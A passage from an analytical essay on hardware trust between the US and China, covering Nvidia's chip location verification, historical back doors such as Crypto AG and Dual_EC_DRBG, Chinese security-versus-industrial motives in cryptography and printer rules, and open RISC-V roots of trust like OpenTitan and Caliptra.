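Nvidia had already announced on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia presented it as a way to combat smuggling. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and will let Nvidia verify their identity and location during American government inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now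 comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program on the server that reads operating data and sends it to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. It supports the H200 but provides signed attestation only on Nvidia's two newer generations, so a dishonest operator should find it easier to fake reports of an H200's location.

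### One state's check, the other's risk

American supporters of location verification argue that it is neither a back door nor a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says a back door is hidden, whereas the chip's owner would control the verification software and could see what it did. The software would run separately from the AI workload and could not slow the chip down or disable it. The group quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

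This argument is good for the function as its supporters describe it, but less convincing about what the function could become. A chip that answers location checks needs a key and a way to communicate, and some of its software must be hard for the operator to falsify. Whoever signs that software could replace it with a version that collects more information or won't run. The owner's control also means less if the manufacturer makes the software a condition of sale, as Nvidia now does for neoclouds.

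According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), one supporter praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". From Beijing's point of view, the check enforces a policy aimed at China. It gives China no information about American chips in return.

Evidence that location checks are practical can also strengthen Chinese suspicions. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the proposed mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible, and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. However, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not confirm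 this. Foster saw the remark as support for the bill, but a Chinese official could cite it to support the CAC's claim that the technology was mature. The remark shows at most that Nvidia could add the function, not that the H20 already had it.

The testing of H200s raised a similar problem. To assure Washington, the American conditions required an independent laboratory in the United States to check the chips. This gave Americans physical access to the chips before Chinese buyers received them. Engadget reported that Chinese officials feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through American territory.

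Chinese officials have not always described location checks as a security threat, though. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the three chip bills in July 2026 for politicising trade and damaging supply chains. The embassy statement quoted there does not mention back doors. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* (Global Times). Removing every possible back door would not resolve these complaints.

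An AI agreement would need both states to consent to a verification function before it goes into a chip. Each would have to know what the function reports and who can change it. A mutual check would also be easier to defend in Beijing than one that only helps the United States enforce its export rules. But the CAC could reasonably object to a mechanism that both governments had approved if one American company could still alter it alone.

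### What a vendor could offer as evidence

A company facing questions like those the CAC put to Nvidia could begin by documenting every way to access the chip, including interfaces for testing and repair. It could let reviewers read the firmware's source code and give them the tools to build it. If their build had the same hash as the firmware in the chip, they would know they had read the source code for that firmware. The company could also support tests on chips that reviewers had bought from ordinary customers, so that it could not prepare special samples.

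Britain tried something similar with Huawei. From 2010 the company paid for a centre in England where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because staff could not confirm that the code they had inspected was the code in use. British officials blamed the faults they found on poor engineering, not the Chinese government. The inspections made particular suspicions easier to test but did not settle whether to trust Huawei. In 2020 Britain decided to remove the company from its 5G networks, after American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's chip supply.

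Inspection has limits even when the vendor cooperates fully. If a chip were designed to disable itself on receiving one secret 128-bit number, testers trying a billion numbers a second would need around 10²² years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. They could look for the circuit instead, but a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and examining its layers usually destroys the chip and covers only that one unit.

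Testing a sample helps if the same change is in every chip, but much less if someone has altered only a few. If k chips in a shipment of N are altered and reviewers take apart n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000 have been altered, reviewers who take apart 100 have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of them. To reach 95 percent, they would have to destroy about 2,600 chips.

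Proving that a back door exists is much easier than proving that none exists, because one working demonstration is enough. Chinese laboratories could obtain H20s, yet the CAC has not published a demonstration, which counts slightly in Nvidia's favour. It would count for more if the CAC had a record of publishing its findings. An agency that discovered a back door might also keep it secret to protect its methods or to use it.

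A vendor can make some back doors less useful without proving that they are absent. If the data centre blocks all outside connections to the chips, nobody can send them a shutdown command over the internet, though a hidden timer would still shut them down. The vendor could also design the chip to accept new firmware only if both the vendor and the customer have signed it. Otherwise, an update installed after an inspection could invalidate the results.

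## Telling a security motive from an industrial one

Inspections, access to source code and double-signed firmware can reassure a government that fears what a foreign chip might do, but they don't help a government that wants its own companies to sell more chips. A negotiator who mistakes an industrial motive for a security one may spend years preparing evidence that won't change the government's position. One who makes the opposite mistake may give up on a concern that evidence could have resolved.

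Security fears also differ. A government may suspect a hidden function in the chip, or it may expect the supplier to stop deliveries one day. Inspection can reduce the first fear but not the second, because a chip with no hidden function is just as easy to embargo.

### What each motive predicts

| Question | Fear of a hidden function | Fear of a supply cut-off | Wish to build up Chinese industry |
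|---|---|---|---|
| Which products do the rules cover? | Parts that run code or hold keys, in sensitive systems | Any part that is hard to replace | Products that Chinese firms make or soon could |
| Is inspection enough? | Possibly, if it is thorough | No, but stockpiles or a local factory may be | No |
| Can foreign firms get certificates? | Yes, if they disclose enough | Yes, if nobody abroad can stop production | Rarely, or on worse terms |
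| When do new rules appear? | After discoveries of spying or flaws | After embargoes | When domestic firms are ready to supply |
| Do the rules bend under lobbying? | For technical arguments | When there is no substitute | When foreign governments threaten to retaliate |

Retaliation is another possible motive. A rule issued days after a foreign sanction may be intended to hurt the country that imposed it, whatever the rule does for security or industry.

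A government can have all these motives at once. For any single rule, the useful question is whether the government would have made it without the benefit to Chinese companies. Call this hypothesis S, and call the opposite, that the rule depended on that benefit, hypothesis I. A piece of evidence E then changes the odds as follows:

odds(S : I, given E) = odds(S : I) × P(E | S) / P(E | I)

A ministry would be likely to buy Chinese processors whether China's motive was security or industrial policy. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the purchase barely changes the odds of one motive over the other.

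### Reasons to fear foreign hardware

The case of Crypto AG is a strong argument for domestic cryptography. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The CIA kept its share until 2018. According to the Post, China never bought the machines because it suspected the company's ties to the West.

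American agencies have also tampered with equipment after it left the manufacturer. An NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in May 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, installing implants and sending the boxes on to the customer. A photograph shows them opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. This could have been done without Cisco's knowledge, so even an honest assurance from the company would not have protected the buyer. China's worry about Nvidia chips that pass through American territory therefore has some basis.

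Cryptographers suspect the NSA of planting a weakness in an algorithm as well. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. They can reconstruct sQ from the output by trying the few missing digits, and then calculate:

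e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knows e, the secret number relating those points, can use the generator's output to calculate its next internal state and every later output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after Snowden's disclosures. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept e. A generator like this would also undermine China's SM2 signatures, which depend on unpredictable random numbers.

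These precedents make the fear reasonable, but they don't show that it produced any particular rule. China restricted foreign cryptographic products in 1999 and began work on the TCM in 2006, before most of these cases were public. The precedents also weaken one of the tests in the table. Many governments used Crypto AG's machines for decades without finding the weakness, so a government that remembers the case might reject inspection as a safeguard purely for security reasons.

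China also has good reason to fear losing supplies. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and recovered only after Washington lifted the ban in July. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. A year later it extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and Huawei lost its main manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Both cases give China a reason to replace foreign parts even if they have passed every inspection. An industrial motive would lead to the same replacement, so rules made after 2018 are harder to interpret than earlier ones.

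### WAPI and the cryptographic approvals

The wireless standard WAPI is the best early evidence of an industrial motive. In 2003 China announced that all wireless network equipment sold there would soon have to use it. China had a security reason for a new standard, because researchers had broken WEP, the usual protection for wireless networks, in 2001. But WAPI relied on a secret encryption algorithm, which the government gave to only about two dozen Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of these companies, possibly a competitor, and share technical details of its products. After senior American officials complained, China agreed in April 2004 to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

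Keeping the algorithm now called SM4 secret greatly helped the companies that had it but did little for security, because anyone could have bought a wireless router and taken it apart. China published the algorithm in 2006.

According to a database of trade restrictions kept by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, an unpublished rule has again required wireless equipment to use WAPI since 2009. Phone makers complied by adding WAPI alongside the international method. A phone with both is no safer if its owner connects with the international one, so this version of the rule helped WAPI more than it helped users.

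ECIPE also relays reports that, in practice, only Chinese-owned companies could get approval to develop, make or sell encryption products under the 1999 regulations, which excluded even foreign-owned companies incorporated in China. In 2000 China told its trading partners that it would require Chinese-only encryption just for products whose core function was encryption. In 2007 the cryptography regulator began to treat the TPM and smart cards as such products, so the promise no longer protected them. China issued the first TCM specification that December. The authorities shut out the foreign chip at about the time they had a domestic replacement, which fits an industrial motive, but a careful security agency might also have waited for a replacement before removing the original.

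The Cryptography Law has since promised equal treatment to foreign-invested companies. The number of certificates these companies have obtained since 2020 would be better evidence than the law's wording.

An older version of the graded protection rules went further than the current standard. According to ECIPE, it barred foreign products from systems at level three and above, and required suppliers to disclose source code and encryption keys. Key components also had to contain Chinese intellectual property. The source code requirement fits a fear of hidden functions. The intellectual property requirement is harder to explain that way, because who owns a patent doesn't affect what the code does, although it would matter to a government that feared losing a licence. Some schools and hospitals also put these requirements in their tenders, which is a broad scope for a national security rule.

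CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, a 2018 analysis by an American think tank, describes a dispute within the standards committee TC260 over interoperability with the TPM. A working group that included foreign companies voted the initiative down. TC260 then moved the matter to its encryption group, which admits no foreign members. Moving it after losing the vote looks more like a way around the objections than a security precaution, although many states do keep some cryptographic work to themselves.

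### The office-equipment standard

A printer in a ministry receives a complete copy of every document officials print, and it usually has a network connection. Security concerns alone can therefore explain rules on printer security. In April 2022, three state technical bodies and three Chinese manufacturers proposed a new standard for printers, scanners and copiers. TC260 issued it as GB/T 29244-2024 after two and a half years of argument. SESEC tracked the drafts.

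| Subject | First draft, 2022 | Draft for comment, August 2023 | Final text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Design, production and maintenance in China | Clause excluding foreign supply chains removed | Still removed |
| Supply record | No history of cut-offs caused by politics, diplomacy or trade | Removed | Still removed |
| TCM | Mandatory | Dropped from the firmware clause, but still in dispute | Optional |
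| Scope | Government and critical infrastructure | All office devices | All office devices |

The 2022 list of key components is the most revealing part. Suppliers would have had to use Chinese laser scanners, motors, resistors and capacitors as well as Chinese main control chips. A control chip runs firmware and could hide a back door, but an ordinary resistor has no memory and runs no code, so a fear of hidden functions cannot explain its place on the list. A fear of embargoes could explain it, since nobody can build a printer without resistors, and the clause about past cut-offs shows that the drafters had embargoes in mind. But resistors are cheap and easy to stockpile, so the simplest explanation is a plan to reserve the whole supply chain for Chinese companies. Three of the six proposers were manufacturers that stood to gain.

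The demand for a TCM is more ambiguous. It would have put Chinese cryptography and a Chinese certificate in every printer, which is a security goal. But a Chinese-made TPM with SM algorithms could have met much of that need, and the draft cited the TCM's own standard, GB/T 29829.

SESEC reported in 2023 that foreign manufacturers objected mainly to the cost of switching from TPMs. Officials made the TCM optional for everyone, and SESEC concluded that foreign suppliers could accept the final text without technical barriers to trade. If officials had seriously feared that foreign TPMs exposed government documents, the cost argument would probably not have succeeded, and they would have kept the requirement at least for government printers, which were the original subject.

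The retreat also has a security explanation. Other rules already require operators of critical infrastructure to use certified cryptography, so TC260 may have decided that a printer standard did not need to repeat the requirement. The standard is only a recommendation, but CSIS warns that recommended standards often become compulsory in practice, because state buyers write them into tenders or customers insist on a certificate. The new standard took effect on 1 April 2025, according to the catalogue entry *GB/T 29244-2024*. If government tenders since then have regularly asked for the optional TCM, foreign companies won less than they thought.

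The case still suggests that China's demand for a TCM is sometimes negotiable, at least in equipment that matters less than a server.

### Printers again, in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) opened the country's first national security investigation under its Foreign Trade Law. It covered imported printers and copiers with foreign system software, which the ministry defined as drivers and embedded software that foreigners develop, test or maintain.

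Retaliation explains part of the timing. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who listed the investigation among China's responses to American measures. Five days earlier, Washington had blacklisted more than 40 Chinese companies over alleged forced labour. According to Han Kun, the Cybersecurity Review Office announced a review of products from the American security company Palo Alto Networks on 6 August.

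The security concern was older than the dispute, though. Han Kun notes that the Ministry of State Security warned in June 2025 about leaks through printer drivers, electromagnetic signals and stored data. In July 2026 the ministry warned that foreign organisations were buying used printers to recover secret files from their parts. The earlier warning about drivers is more relevant to an investigation of foreign software. The trade in used printers is a poor reason for one, because a Chinese printer with an unwiped disk leaks just as much.

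The terms of the investigation give mixed evidence of its motive. They cover software by who wrote or maintains it, regardless of the brand, as one would expect if the concern were hidden functions. But they cover only imported machines, even though a printer assembled in China with the same foreign firmware would be just as risky. This may be because the Foreign Trade Law deals only with trade. The ministry will also examine domestic demand, the condition of Chinese manufacturers and their ability to replace imports. Han Kun concludes that the investigation goes well beyond technical security.

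The terms also do not single out American companies. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-security centre, warns that the terms could cover Japanese manufacturers. Pure retaliation against Washington would have been narrower, like the finance ministry's decision in June 2026 to bar government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies (Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre, 2026).

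China was also in a position to restrict printers. China Tech Bite, an unsigned blog that cites customs data, puts imports at 8.5 million machines in 2025, down from about 11 million in 2021, and exports at 45.7 million. It says Chinese brands' share of the domestic market for A4 laser printers rose from 16 percent in 2010 to 42 percent in 2024. If these figures are right, the investigation came when domestic suppliers were ready to replace foreign ones.

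The ministry had imposed no import limits when it opened the investigation, and it has 12 months to finish, with a possible extension. A ruling that let foreign companies keep selling after a firmware inspection would support the security explanation. A quota or tariff would not, because neither would make the printers that are still imported safer.

### What officials, companies and analysts argue

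Chinese officials treat the two motives as compatible. The commerce ministry promised to uphold both "the lawful rights and interests of China's domestic industries" and national security. The trade chamber for machinery and electronics, in a statement carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026), likewise said it would help safeguard industrial development and national security. On this view, a country cannot be secure without its own chip industry. The argument is reasonable for processors and telecoms equipment, but it has no obvious limit, because almost any industry is useful in a crisis.

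The Chinese engineers around Shen Changxiang wanted the state to pay for replacing foreign technology and to inspect whatever remained. The demand for inspection fits a security motive. But Shen and his colleagues had designed the replacement, so their technical criticism of foreign technology needs checking on its merits.

Foreign companies complain about cost, forced disclosure and duplicate product lines. They have a commercial interest in these complaints, and a high cost does not show that the security risk is imaginary. Their complaint about disclosure also conflicts with the usual advice to answer security fears with evidence, because a company that refuses to show its source code cannot reasonably object when the buyer won't settle for inspection.

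CSIS argued in 2018 that Chinese rules were deliberately vague so that regulators could apply them harshly when it suited them. It predicted that cybersecurity reviews would be among China's first tools against American companies in a trade war. Micron's failed review in 2023 and the Palo Alto Networks announcement fit this prediction quite well. A Chinese official could answer that reviews should follow American sanctions because sanctions increase the real risk of supplies being cut off. This is a good argument for reviewing products that China cannot easily replace, but it is weaker for printers.

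CSIS also points out that separate standards hurt Chinese exporters, which must build one product for home and another for abroad. This is slight evidence against a purely industrial motive, although a protected home market may be worth more to these companies than the extra cost.

### Evidence that fits either motive

In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body, published its first list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. All 18 processors came from Chinese companies. The centre assesses security as well as the developer's core technology and ability to keep supplying the product. Either motive would produce an all-Chinese list, especially after the American embargoes. The list would be better evidence of motive if Intel or AMD had submitted a processor with full documentation and failed, but it is unclear whether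 either applied. The exclusion is also not total, since central state organs can still buy some desktops with Intel or AMD processors.

Sales figures don't separate the two motives either. Hygon's revenue reached 14.38 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) in 2025, 57 percent more than in 2024, and ServerNews reports that the company credited rising demand for high-end domestic chips. Quartr's *Hygon Information Technology (688041) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives further growth of 68 percent in the first quarter. Buyers' fears of back doors or embargoes would have increased Hygon's sales, and so would officials' desire for a national champion. Because Hygon also makes AI accelerators, the boom in AI computing and American limits on what Nvidia can sell would have increased them too.

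Other Chinese chip companies also grew. Xinhua Finance's *128 Semiconductor Companies on STAR Market Post Combined Revenue* (2026) reports that chip companies listed on Shanghai's technology board earned 25 percent more in 2025, and attributes part of the increase to national investment funds and state research projects. This state support shows that China has an industrial policy, which nobody disputes, but not that the policy explains the rules on security chips.

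Loongson had revenue of 635 million yuan, less than a twentieth of Hygon's, and made a loss. Its processors use its own instruction set, so it depends less on foreign technology than Hygon does. If control had been the buyers' main concern, Loongson should have done better. Buyers apparently put a high value on running existing x86 software. The sales figures are evidence of customers' priorities, but only weak evidence of why the government wants them to buy Chinese processors.

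The preference for Chinese algorithms is equally unhelpful for telling the two motives apart, because it protects against a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG and also gives Chinese companies a head start.

### How American rules compare

American government agencies must also use cryptography that their own authorities have approved. Under NIST's FIPS 140 standard, an accredited laboratory tests each cryptographic module, and agencies may protect sensitive unclassified data only with modules that pass. NIST has not approved the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 or SM4, so a security chip with only these algorithms would fail, much as a chip without them may fail in China.

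But foreigners have had far more influence on the American system than on the Chinese one. Two Belgian cryptographers designed AES, which NIST chose in an open international competition. TPMs from the German company Infineon and the European company STMicroelectronics have passed FIPS validation. An ordinary American company can ignore FIPS unless a customer or regulator requires it, whereas China's graded protection standard imposes cryptography requirements on many commercial networks.

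The United States also wants domestic control of manufacturing for its most sensitive chips. Since the early 2000s, the Defense Department has accredited "trusted" factories to make custom chips for weapons and intelligence systems. In 2015 GlobalFoundries, owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought IBM's chip plants and took over this work under American supervision. The department evidently cared more about where the factory was and who had access to it than about who profited. Its policy is almost purely a security rule and covers a small part of the market.

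American bans on Chinese equipment are much broader. A 2018 law stops federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, or from dealing with contractors that use it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a list of equipment it considers too risky to authorise for sale. Gökce (2026), in *China to tighten export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US*, reports that the FCC recently added advanced robots and power inverters to the list. CISTEC describes bans on new foreign-made drones and home routers. In August 2026 the FCC was planning to limit imports of new Chinese data-centre equipment, according to the Shenzhen centre.

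A ban on routers from every foreign country raises the same doubts about motive as China's printer investigation. A router from an allied country is much less likely to serve Chinese intelligence, and banning it benefits American manufacturers. The FCC has also restricted its recognition of Chinese test laboratories, although, according to CISTEC, they test about three-quarters of the devices the FCC certifies. China requires domestic testing for its own compulsory product mark.

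A preference for domestic algorithms, laboratories and factories is therefore not unique to China. The two countries differ more in how they make and apply their rules. The American bans are published and name the companies or products they cover, and the targets can go to court. Huawei sued over the 2018 law and lost, while the phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 against its listing as a Chinese military company. China never said publicly what was wrong with Micron's chips, and it never published the WAPI rule of 2009. It has also written its own parallel standard for the security module, while American agencies buy modules that follow an international one.

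### Testing the motive with an offer

A negotiator can learn more from China's response to a concrete offer than from its past rules. Suppose a foreign supplier offers a chip that Chinese laboratories can fully inspect, with firmware that needs signatures from both sides. If China accepts, its main fear was a function hidden in the chip.

If China refuses, the supplier can add enough spare chips for the life of the system, stored in China. If China then accepts, that would suggest its remaining worry was losing supply. If it still insists on a Chinese factory, it may want the business, or it may have concluded from Crypto AG that no inspection is good enough. The size of the order helps to show which. A few thousand devices for checking compliance with an AI agreement are not a market worth protecting, as millions of printers are, so an industrial motive should have much less influence on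 the talks about them.

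## Building on open designs: RISC-V roots of trust

A supplier that wants to offer China a fully inspectable chip could start from a design that anyone can read. Two groups have published such designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google started with the British non-profit lowRISC, includes a separate security chip that can do the job of a TPM. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded in 2022, is a block of circuitry built into a larger chip. Both use processor cores based on RISC-V, an instruction set that companies can use without paying for a licence.

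An open design reduces a buyer's dependence on the designer, but the buyer still has to verify that the chip it receives matches the published design.

### What "open" can refer to

An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor can execute. Hygon needed AMD's licence partly because Intel and AMD control the x86 instruction set. The RISC-V instruction set began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, and its specification is free to use. A company can still keep the circuits of its RISC-V cores secret, though. For example, Nvidia has said that each of its chips contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, but their presence did not enable the CAC to look for back doors in the H20.

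| Layer | What it contains | How open it is in OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The commands a processor understands | Open |
| Core | The circuits that carry out the commands | Open |
| Root-of-trust design | The core, cryptographic circuits, key manager and memory controllers | Open, except for analogue parts |
| Firmware | Boot code and cryptographic library | Open, except for some vendor software |
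| Design tools | Programs that turn code into a chip layout | Free tools for simulation, usually commercial ones for production |
| Manufacturing data | The foundry's logic cells, memory blocks and layout rules | Closed |

Foundries normally give their manufacturing data only to customers who sign confidentiality agreements. The exceptions cover old processes. In 2020, for example, the American foundry SkyWater and Google published the data for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which is roughly two decades behind the leading edge.

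### OpenTitan

OpenTitan's datasheet for Earl Grey, the first production chip, lists a 100 MHz processor core called Ibex, 1 MB of flash memory, 128 KB of working memory and 32 KB of permanent boot code. Two copies of the core run in step so that the chip can detect a fault in one of them. Dedicated circuits handle AES and hashing, and a programmable accelerator does the large-number arithmetic for public-key signatures. A key manager derives keys without revealing them to software.

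OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* documentation divides authority over the chip between two parties. The "silicon creator" puts its public keys into the chip during manufacture, and the "silicon owner" adds its own keys later. The chip then starts in this order:

1. The boot code in read-only memory checks the creator's signature on a second stage, called ROM_EXT.
2. ROM_EXT checks the owner's signature on the owner's bootloader.
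3. ROM_EXT derives the chip's identity keys and, on request, signs a certificate describing the chip's state.
4. The owner's bootloader starts the rest of the owner's software.

If a check fails and there is no valid spare copy, the chip does not start.

Transferring ownership of an OpenTitan chip lets the owner decide when to update its own software, which Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents as full control of the update schedule. But only the creator can sign ROM_EXT, which runs before the owner's software and handles the identity keys. The creator stays the same for the life of the chip, even if the owner changes. The creator can also limit a signature to particular devices, which is useful for testing. However, this means that a malicious ROM_EXT, if someone managed to install it, could work only on one customer's chips, so other customers would be unlikely to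 discover it.

A buyer also needs to know whether it can become the owner. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes two ways to approve a new owner, with a signature from either the creator or the current owner. In a third arrangement, the manufacturer permanently fixes one owner.

lowRISC maintains the project, and its member organisations guide it through a governing board and a technical committee. The Apache 2.0 licence lets companies modify the design, manufacture it and keep their changes private, according to OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Paying members also receive integration guides and certification documents that are not public.

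The closed parts are small but important. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* says chip designers must get a source of randomness, sensors, memories and power circuits from chip makers or foundries, usually on closed terms. In Earl Grey, an analogue block contains the clocks, voltage regulators, tamper sensors and random number source. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* says Nuvoton, the Taiwanese manufacturer, controls whether most of that block's countermeasures are on.

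Open circuits test the random numbers before the chip uses them, but these tests can miss a generator whose output someone else can predict. Such a generator would expose the chip's signing keys, so a suspicious state would have reason to first examine the closed block that produces the numbers.

Chromebooks containing OpenTitan chips went on sale in March 2026. Google expected to use the chips in its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second generation. lowRISC says the chips are not available on the open market, so a Chinese laboratory that wanted samples would have to remove them from finished products or have the design manufactured.

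Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute, has independently tested OpenTitan chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how testers etched and milled the chips open, fired lasers at them to cause faults and measured their emissions for traces of secret keys. According to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the work led to several hardening measures, which suggests that the testers found weaknesses. They also helped to improve a public set of tests that other laboratories can repeat. However, the evaluation examined resistance to attack, and Fraunhofer does not report comparing the circuits with the design files.

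### Caliptra

Caliptra is for processors, AI chips, network cards and drives in data centres. *Caliptra*, a draft specification from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, describes two modes. In passive mode, the larger chip's own boot code measures each piece of firmware and sends the result to Caliptra to store and sign. In subsystem mode, Caliptra starts the chain of trust and authorises the rest of the chip's firmware.

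In passive mode, Caliptra has the same weakness as a TPM because it depends on boot code that somebody else wrote. The draft lists false measurements from the larger chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure alongside it.

A TPM records measurements in registers, but Caliptra also builds them into its keys. In simplified form, with f as a one-way function:

C₀ = f(S, F)

C₁ = f(C₀, d, m₁)

C₂ = f(C₁, m₂)

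S is a secret set at the factory, and F is a secret that the owner can add. d is the chip's debugging state, and m₁ and m₂ are the measurements of Caliptra's first and second firmware stages. The chip derives a signing key from each C. If someone changes the firmware or opens the chip for debugging, the later keys change, and the altered chip can't sign with the old keys.

The owner's secret gives some protection against a factory that kept a copy of S. The owner can permanently write up to two random 16-byte values into the chip. A thief who has S must then also guess at least 128 bits to imitate the chip. This works only if the genuine chip was present when the owner first registered the new key. CHIPS Alliance warns that otherwise a thief with S could register a forged key.

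Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner. If the owner's key is recorded in the chip's fuses, the vendor cannot issue an update alone. That would address one reasonable Chinese worry about foreign chips, although the vendor still certifies the chip's initial identity.

The four founding companies, all American, make up the technical committee, which settles major issues by a three-quarters vote, so three can outvote the fourth, according to CHIPS Alliance's conference presentation *Caliptra* (2025). Anyone may contribute code or use the design, but a Chinese company would have no vote on what goes into it.

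Version 2.1 came out in October 2025 with post-quantum signatures and key exchange (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced October conference talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware and more extensive tests of the cryptographic circuits and the core. The specification doesn't cover foundry parts, analogue circuits, physical layout or testing after manufacture.

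### Adding Chinese algorithms

Neither design lists SM2, SM3 or SM4, but someone could add them. How much work that takes depends mostly on whether the Chinese algorithms have to cover the first boot step.

SM2 signatures would be the easiest addition to OpenTitan. Its accelerator is programmable and already handles both NIST's curves and a German one, so SM2 would need new software and careful protection against leaks, but probably no new circuits. Ibex could compute SM3 in software, though slowly. If the software took 50 cycles per byte, a 100 MHz core would take 8 seconds to measure 16 MB of firmware. A dedicated circuit that handled one byte per cycle would take 0.16 seconds at the same clock speed.

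As a compromise, a chip could use the optional instructions for speeding up SM3 and SM4 that the RISC-V standard has included since 2021. OpenTitan's datasheet for the second-generation chip lists several related cryptography instructions but not these. Adding them would be a fairly small change to the core.

Adding Chinese algorithms only in software would leave a foreign algorithm at the root, because nobody can rewrite the boot code that checks the first signature. Replacing that algorithm requires a new chip. Certification might also require one, since Li and Liu wrote in 2015 that ordinary chips running Chinese algorithms in software did not qualify. A new set of manufacturing masks can cost from several hundred thousand dollars on an old process to several million on a newer one. The company would also have to extend the design's tests (OpenTitan runs more than 40,000 every night) and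 pay for Chinese certification. lowRISC offers to implement new algorithms as a paid service.

This is a small sum for a state, and far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars in licence fees that Hygon's joint ventures owed AMD.

Caliptra is a harder case for political reasons. CHIPS Alliance intends companies to adopt the design unmodified, and under Caliptra's threat model, algorithms not approved by NIST are treated as providing no security. This rule is a cautious engineering choice rather than a finding about the SM algorithms, since it also excludes ChaCha20, which much of the internet uses. A Chinese version would still be a separate design, and its makers would have to copy over every later security fix themselves.

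### China's stake in RISC-V

RISC-V appeals to China because no company can withdraw a licence for it. The body that maintains the standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members raised concerns about political disruption. Chinese organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and ZTE, have held about half of its most senior memberships. Membership gives them a say in how the standard develops, but using the standard doesn't require membership.

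In March 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that eight Chinese government bodies were drafting the first national guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips. The CAC was one of the eight, which suggests that security was part of the purpose. Local governments had supported RISC-V for years, starting with Shanghai in 2018.

The best-known Chinese open core is XiangShan, from the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The institute publishes the design under a Chinese open-source licence. It had the first version manufactured on a 28-nanometre process and designed the second for 14 nanometres. Its developers compare the third, Kunminghu, with the Neoverse N2, a server core that Arm announced in 2020. XiangShan could replace the main processor in a server but is not a root of trust, because it has no key store, certificates or tamper sensors.

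Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have also worked on isolation. Their system, Penglai, creates enclaves, which are protected areas of memory that the operating system cannot read. In a 2021 paper, they reported running more than a thousand enclaves at once and protecting up to 512 GB of memory, with an overhead of about 5 percent for memory-intensive programs. The published code includes SM2 and SM3 for attestation. However, an enclave's attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signs it can be trusted, so Penglai would still need an underlying root of trust.

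Government purchasing has moved more slowly. The 2024 specification for central government desktops names six Chinese processor suppliers, but none for a RISC-V chip. Buyers who need existing Windows or Linux software still have good reasons to choose x86 or Arm.

### The American argument about cooperation

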